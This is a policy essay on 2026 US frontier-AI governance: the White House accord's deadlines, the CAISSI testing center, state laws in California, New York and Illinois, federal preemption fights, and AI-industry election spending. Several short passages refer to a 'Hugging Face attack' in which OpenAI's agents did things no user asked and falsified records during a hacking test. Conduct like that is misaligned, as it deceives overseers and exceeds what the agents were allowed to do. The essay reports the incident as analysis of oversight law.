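The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, company representatives met the White House's Super Intelligence Force and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates and lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
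|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they have standards to audit against. The participants have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model.

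*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". It is also unclear who would detect a missed deadline, since the Associated Press found in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

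A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies for deceiving the public, and California is already using OpenAI's safety assurances against the company. A promise to hire an auditor by December 31 is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could face serious legal trouble, while one that openly announced a delay probably would not.

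The best argument for a voluntary accord is speed. Its first deadlines come about three months after the signing. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its duties would begin 18 months later. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants the government to collaborate with industry and warns against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Collaboration could well get auditors into six companies before Congress votes. But the companies can abandon voluntary terms just as quickly, and they are most likely to want to when an auditor finds something expensive to fix. The accord would therefore be most useful if Congress followed it with a law.

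### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing center

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump picked in 2025 to lead the Federal Trade Commission. The group adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. That gives it until about February 12, 2027.

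It began by commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council will assess risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". Trump appointed Huang and Zuckerberg to the council in March, so two of the accord's signatories will help judge the dangers of their own products. They know the technology well, but the report would be more credible if people without a stake in the companies wrote it.

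Scientists at CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, already test AI models for the government. In May the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center then stopped publishing its safety reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives a possible reason, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. According to that story, officials told the center to pause the reports while the government carried out Trump's June order. The framework was ready by August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research.

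The center has also begun reporting informally to the White House, according to former officials in the same Associated Press story, carried by ABC News. The Information had earlier reported, according to Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to help manage the center around April, and that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems.

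That explanation is plausible because several agencies share the work of reviewing models and need someone to coordinate them. Cairncross's office also handles cybersecurity, which the classified tests measure. The same office refused to release the framework. If the move goes ahead, an official who has publicly warned against overregulation will help supervise the people whose findings might justify more regulation.

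The center never had much legal independence, since the president can fire the commerce secretary, but it had some distance from politics and scientists who published their results. Being closer to the president might bring it useful funding. Critics worry, however, that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the industry, though nobody has shown that an official changed a result.

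In a statement to the Associated Press, the White House mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and the commissioned report, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The statement did not address who supervises the testers or why their reports stopped.

The Associated Press compared the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers can use those results and would notice if a popular model were missing. CAISSI could similarly publish its overall findings after a company has fixed the weaknesses, without giving hackers instructions. If it does so from inside the White House, and some of the findings embarrass American companies, the fears about its independence will look exaggerated.

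## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

A government can also resist public decisions about frontier AI by taking power away from the legislatures where people could make them, which so far have mostly been state legislatures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override such state laws, sometimes without a federal rule to replace them.

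### The bill California rejected

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required frontier companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a kill switch. For a first violation that hurt people or property, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

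Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether the models were used in risky settings, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Eight members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

Wiener said while running for Congress that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but he is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model doing things no user had asked for if that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because an auditor would have had to find the flaws in OpenAI's test environment before the agents did.

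### What SB 53 requires

A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that several states had moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 fits that description because it requires companies to publish certain information and keep their own promises, but does not let the state block a model.

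*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires every developer above the computing threshold to publish a short report with each new model, with basics such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

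Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger to the authorities. A large developer that breaks the transparency rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

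Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of punishment by writing a vague framework instead of making precise promises.

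### The first year of SB 53

In August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

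OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the attack. But the official testified on August 10, and METR did not publish its evidence until August 26, so the office may not have known about the falsified records when it reached its view.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) By that standard the law's first year was disappointing, because the public learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and investigators it had invited in, rather than through the state.

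Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public could not have demanded to see it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year. This secrecy has a security reason, but it means voters will learn little about individual companies from the reports.

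Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. No penalty under the law has become public. State lawyers were monitoring the industry's compliance with California law while they investigated OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November, the caption of his office's complaint cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

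California has started to tighten its rules since the attack. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organizations, and the other creates a registry of auditors that need not open until 2029. Later that month he ordered state agencies to write new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

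### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally much tougher than SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An industry super PAC later spent heavily to keep Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the bill, out of Congress.

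Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and negotiated changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The final law, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's. It omits the bill's ban on dangerous releases and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. New York dropped the ban before the federal government had overridden any state AI law.

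Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts all three laws as enacted. The laws use the same computing threshold and essentially the same $500 million cutoff for large developers, but they differ in other ways.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
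| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

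New York defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California, so a repeat of the July attack might go unreported there too. But New York's new oversight office can write its own rules and might close that gap. Large developers must pay the office's running costs, so it should avoid some of the funding problems of CAISSI, the federal testing center.

Illinois's audit requirement is the strongest check on whether companies are telling the truth. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. The audits could provide some of the verification California lacks, but a company that qualifies before 2028 will not be audited until then.

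### The moratorium that failed

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can therefore pass a statute that cancels state AI laws without replacing them. The House of Representatives tried this in May 2025, when it put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into a large budget bill.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority and limited debate, but its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the funds, though a poor rural state might have found the money hard to refuse.

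Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove it.

Opposition was less solid than the vote count suggests, because some senators joined the majority only once it was clear the moratorium would fail. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* described Cruz as having "narrowly failed", and by September he was working on a new proposal. In November, Republicans were again circulating language to block states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress did not pass that language either.

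The ten-year moratorium is the clearest example of an attempt to stop states from making their own decisions about AI. It offered no federal safety standard, and ten years is a very long time in AI development. Still, its supporters put it to an elected Congress, which debated and rejected it.

### What the executive order could do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

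The order instead gave officials several ways to pressure states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

Each of these has a legal weakness. A lawsuit succeeds only if a judge finds that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and there is no federal frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. An agency generally cannot add conditions to federal money unless Congress allows it, and the Senate had just removed a very similar condition. The FCC can override state rules only on subjects Congress has put under its control, which include phone networks and broadcasting but do not obviously include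 AI models.

The best-known result so far is the Justice Department's decision to join xAI's suit against Colorado, which concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier AI. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law because it makes companies disclose risks without telling them what their models should say. That probably makes the frontier laws harder to attack under the First Amendment, but courts can still block disclosure requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other content.

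ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's order. The order may have discouraged some legislators from trying, but that is hard to measure. It is only partly an example of resistance to public debate. Trump was using pressure to seek what the Senate had refused to enact, but states could still pass laws, and judges would decide whether those laws survived.

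### The 2026 drafts

Unlike earlier attempts to override state AI laws, those of 2026 offered something in return. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than any state requires.

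*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. In *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026), a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate draft that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated in September would also have overridden state laws. In exchange, it would have created a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan reported that companies could have challenged a block in federal court.

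Both drafts would have moved the decision to Washington rather than prevented it. But the three years may be extended. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains one frontier model for the whole country. If California makes the company change how it tests that model, customers in Ohio get the changed model too, although Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislators. The best democratic argument for preemption is that Congress is the only legislature that answers to everyone affected.

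Supporters of preemption also fear that fifty states will pass conflicting AI laws. Complying with them all could cost a small company more than it earns, and might be impossible. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a similar concern about California's new audit laws, warning that a special state system would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

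State laws on frontier safety conflict much less than critics say. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the normal deadline in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws have in effect become a national standard, and CSIS finds similar ideas in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers. Audits could cause real problems, because an auditor accepted in Illinois might not qualify for California's registry. The critics' complaint is also stronger for the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, which apply to far more businesses.

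Some opponents think courts should strike down state laws that affect companies in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges have inferred that states may not unfairly burden that commerce. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, suggested that some California bills might break this rule, according to the TechCrunch interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian companies the same as those from other states, so it would probably survive a similar challenge.

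### What would be left without the states

Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Californians who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna said regulation worked better at the federal level. He may be right, but two years after the bill was vetoed, states had acted and there was still no federal law. If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, SB 53 might never have taken effect, and companies would have faced no law written for frontier models until 2035.

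Congress has sometimes had good reasons to stop states from regulating an industry. Airlines could hardly operate if each state set its own rules for aircraft design. But Congress also created a federal aviation regulator with the power to ground planes. For frontier AI, the federal government has a voluntary accord and a framework it will not publish, and neither can replace a law.

State laws also let Congress see what works before it sets a national rule. California's law has already shown that a reporting threshold based on injuries misses incidents people care about. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January with shorter deadlines, and Illinois will later test whether auditors can do the job. An override now would end these experiments just as they start to produce useful evidence.

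### Why the newest bills leave state laws in place

The three main federal bills of late 2026, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would not override stronger state laws. They treat federal law as a floor, a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A federal ceiling would bar states from setting that stricter deadline.

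Votes are probably the main reason. Nearly all the sponsors are Democrats, and their party's reaction to the June draft showed how much support they would lose over preemption. They have less need to offer it after the midterms. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of power in Congress, although they think a federal standard is now more likely.

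A federal floor would also keep state rules in force during the 18 months after SAFE became law, before most of its duties begin. Opposition from frontier AI companies has weakened too. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, but in 2026 it supported California's two audit laws while still asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. Amodei also wants a federal floor. OpenAI and Anthropic already have to meet the state standards, so keeping those standards costs them less than it would have before SB 53.

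Preemption may well return when the sponsors need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. One possible compromise would override a state rule only after an equally strict federal rule was in force. Three states have already accepted part of this approach. California and New York allow their agencies to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are roughly as strict as their own or stricter, and even federal guidance can qualify. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard would also have to require outside audits as rigorous as those Illinois requires.

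## Industry money, lobbying and pressure on critics

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, thinks this undermines democracy. But most political spending pays for more speech, which is ordinary advocacy. The more serious charge is that the industry makes criticism risky. It is harder to say whether a campaign to defeat one legislator as a warning to others is ordinary advocacy or an attempt to deter critics.

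### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the super PAC's donors as of late April. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given $50 million and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity $100,000. OpenAI itself is not on the list, so calling the group OpenAI's super PAC is slightly inaccurate.

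Its rival, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

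| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| View of state AI laws | Federal rules should override them | Congress should not freeze them without adequate federal safeguards |

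Public First is the less open of the two about its election money. Public First Action has passed about $24 million to its super PACs and does not have to disclose who gave it that money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its own gifts from being spent on elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, the $24 million came from other donors, and the public knows little about who they are, apart from Dario Amodei, who gave the network $1 million. Even under that condition, Anthropic's gifts can indirectly support campaigns by paying for the nonprofit's other work, which frees more of the other donors' money for elections.

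The two networks advertise similarly. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often do not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their ads to each party's voters. Ads like these contribute almost nothing to a debate about AI because viewers cannot tell what the sponsor wants, though they don't stop anyone from speaking.

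### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran this year for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler is giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said his AI legislation had angered the group.

Some observers think Leading the Future meant the attack to discourage other politicians from writing AI laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the message was a threat to target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), saying that one junior member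 of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

But Bores also had wealthy backers. Sledge calculates from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on this year's primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42%, on this one race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the split at about $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Rogelberg counts $19 million for him and $8 million against; her figure for his side includes other groups that favor AI safety. By either count, AI groups supporting Bores spent roughly twice as much as his opponents in the industry.

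He still lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. So if Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, it failed. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

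Bores had other disadvantages. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company whose contracts with immigration authorities are unpopular with many Democrats. It is hard to say how much the attack ads added to these disadvantages.

The attacks on Bores may even have helped him. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin wants AI regulation, so he has a reason to credit the backlash. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also thinks Bores gained support after the attacks. But his rise coincided with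 a very expensive campaign on his behalf, and nobody has separated the effect of the backlash from that of the ads supporting him. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Public First has also spent money against a critic of the industry, Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby when she challenged Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina primary. Its Democratic super PAC spent over $1.6 million in the last week of the race to help Foushee, according to The Nation (2026). Foushee, who sits on a commission drawing up the House Democrats' approach to AI, won. A candidate who distrusts all AI companies could reasonably conclude that either network might spend against her.

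### The general election

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) found that they had put only $8.5 million into the general election by late October. Sledge calculated that just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The observers he interviewed thought the networks had underestimated how unpopular AI had become. Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

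Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate election than on any other close race, supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table uses White's count to show the results of AI spending in this and some other races.

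| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million from Leading the Future for Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins, a Republican | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
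| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

These results are poor evidence that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money. All six losers were Republicans, and Democrats took both chambers of Congress, so a group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them whatever it said about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives opposition to data centers some of the credit for Democratic wins in its headline and summary. The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they were directly about data centers. Stan reports that voters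 rejected the centers in 40 of 41 of them.

The networks have also backed many winners, but win rates are easy to inflate by supporting favorites. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where it backed the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model, and Stan, citing WIRED, says most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats.

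Money spent on a safe seat won't change who wins, but it can still be useful to the donor. Matt Sledge told his colleagues at The Intercept that the aim might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Donations can also help people get meetings. In a 2016 study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with campaign donors, but told only some of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it gives donors a chance to make their case that citizens worried about AI may not get.

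### How much money there was

Campaign Legal Center's $180 million count of AI money covers what donors gave, including gifts to nonprofits, while White's tracker counts the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. White's figure fits her other totals, in which crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million and crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI.

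Of the rest, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end of the campaign, according to Stan. Other money went to staff, state races and nonprofits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, compared with about $125 million in the super PAC's own federal filings. Nonprofits don't have to publish their donors, so outsiders can't fully check the larger figure.

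### Payments through two Delaware companies

A super PAC must tell the FEC whom it pays. By this spring, Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its money, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4%, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Neither company had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found that both were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses.

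The Campaign Legal Center thinks these companies exist to hide the businesses that really make the ads and send the text messages. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that federal law forbids using a shell company this way. The payments have since grown to more than $30 million, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

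Nobody has ruled on the complaint, and the FEC lacks the four commissioners it needs to act. The law allows a complainant to go to court if the agency does nothing for 120 days. That period ended in early September, but a court case could easily outlast the next election.

If the allegation is true, it is a breach of the disclosure rules but a weak example of suppressing debate. Voters can already see who funded the super PACs, though not which consultants were paid. The center suggests an almost sympathetic explanation. Consultants usually work for only one party and may not want their clients to know that they also work for a network that helps the other. The donors to Build American AI and Public First Action matter much more for judging the networks' arguments, and the law lets both nonprofits keep those donors secret.

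### Lobbying and paid influencers

AI companies spend far less on lobbying than their backers spend on elections. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, according to federal disclosures. Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The donations to Leading the Future alone are roughly 40 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year.

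Lobbying may still be the better use of money, because lobbyists can discuss the wording of a bill. In 2023 Time magazine published documents in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk, at about the same time as Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. People who heard only the public statements got a misleading impression of what OpenAI was asking for, although the two positions did not strictly conflict, since a company can want some rules and oppose others. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public through Politico in October, raised a similar question about the gap between what a company says publicly and what it lobbies for.

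Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how much any law changed as a result, but they suggest that election spending, which is easy to count, may get more attention than it deserves. A regulator who knows only what companies choose to share will have trouble asking the right questions, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

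Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, has also funded what WIRED called "a coordinated influence campaign" that began with lifestyle influencers promoting the American AI industry. According to the article's headline, the campaign was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Campaign Legal Center cites WIRED's reporting in its complaint.

Paying people to praise an industry is legal, and companies have long done it. But viewers may think a favorite cook or fitness instructor formed the opinion independently. FEC rules don't generally require influencers to disclose that a political group has paid them. A label disclosing the payment would fix most of the problem without restricting what anyone can say.

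### Whether the spending silenced anyone

The strongest argument that political money can suppress debate is based on the crypto industry's political spending. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was skeptical of crypto, and took credit when he lost. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear. Legislators who have seen a colleague lose may keep quiet even if no one threatens them.

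There is little sign that Leading the Future has frightened legislators into a general retreat, though this kind of silence is very hard to detect because politicians don't announce the bills they have decided not to write. Widespread fear should have made AI bills rarer or weaker after the group attacked Bores, but Illinois passed a frontier AI law with mandatory audits, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block a model. The Hugging Face attack explains some of this, and legislators might have gone further without the threat of attack ads.

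In November Brown won the Ohio Senate seat that JD Vance had vacated, despite $64 million in crypto spending against him, so the threat is probably less frightening now. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, had a similar experience. When the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, he responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. Axios reported in June that he had won his race for the state senate.

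Research on campaigns also gives legislators some reason to worry less about super PAC spending. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper and estimated that ads and other campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. A legislator in a safe seat may therefore still have good reason to fear a super PAC that can find a plausible primary opponent.

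It is still unhealthy for a handful of people to spend $125 million on choosing the legislators who will regulate their investments. The spending gives them far more influence than other citizens have, and they can use it to drown out a critic who remains free to speak. But that is a complaint about inequality in American politics, and it also applies to Public First's donors.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

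OpenAI's subpoenas are better evidence of pressure on critics. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. As part of the case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and anyone who ignores one can be held in contempt of court.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his door in August with a subpoena from OpenAI while he and his wife were having dinner. He said the company wanted his private messages about California's SB 53, including those to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for the bill at the time.

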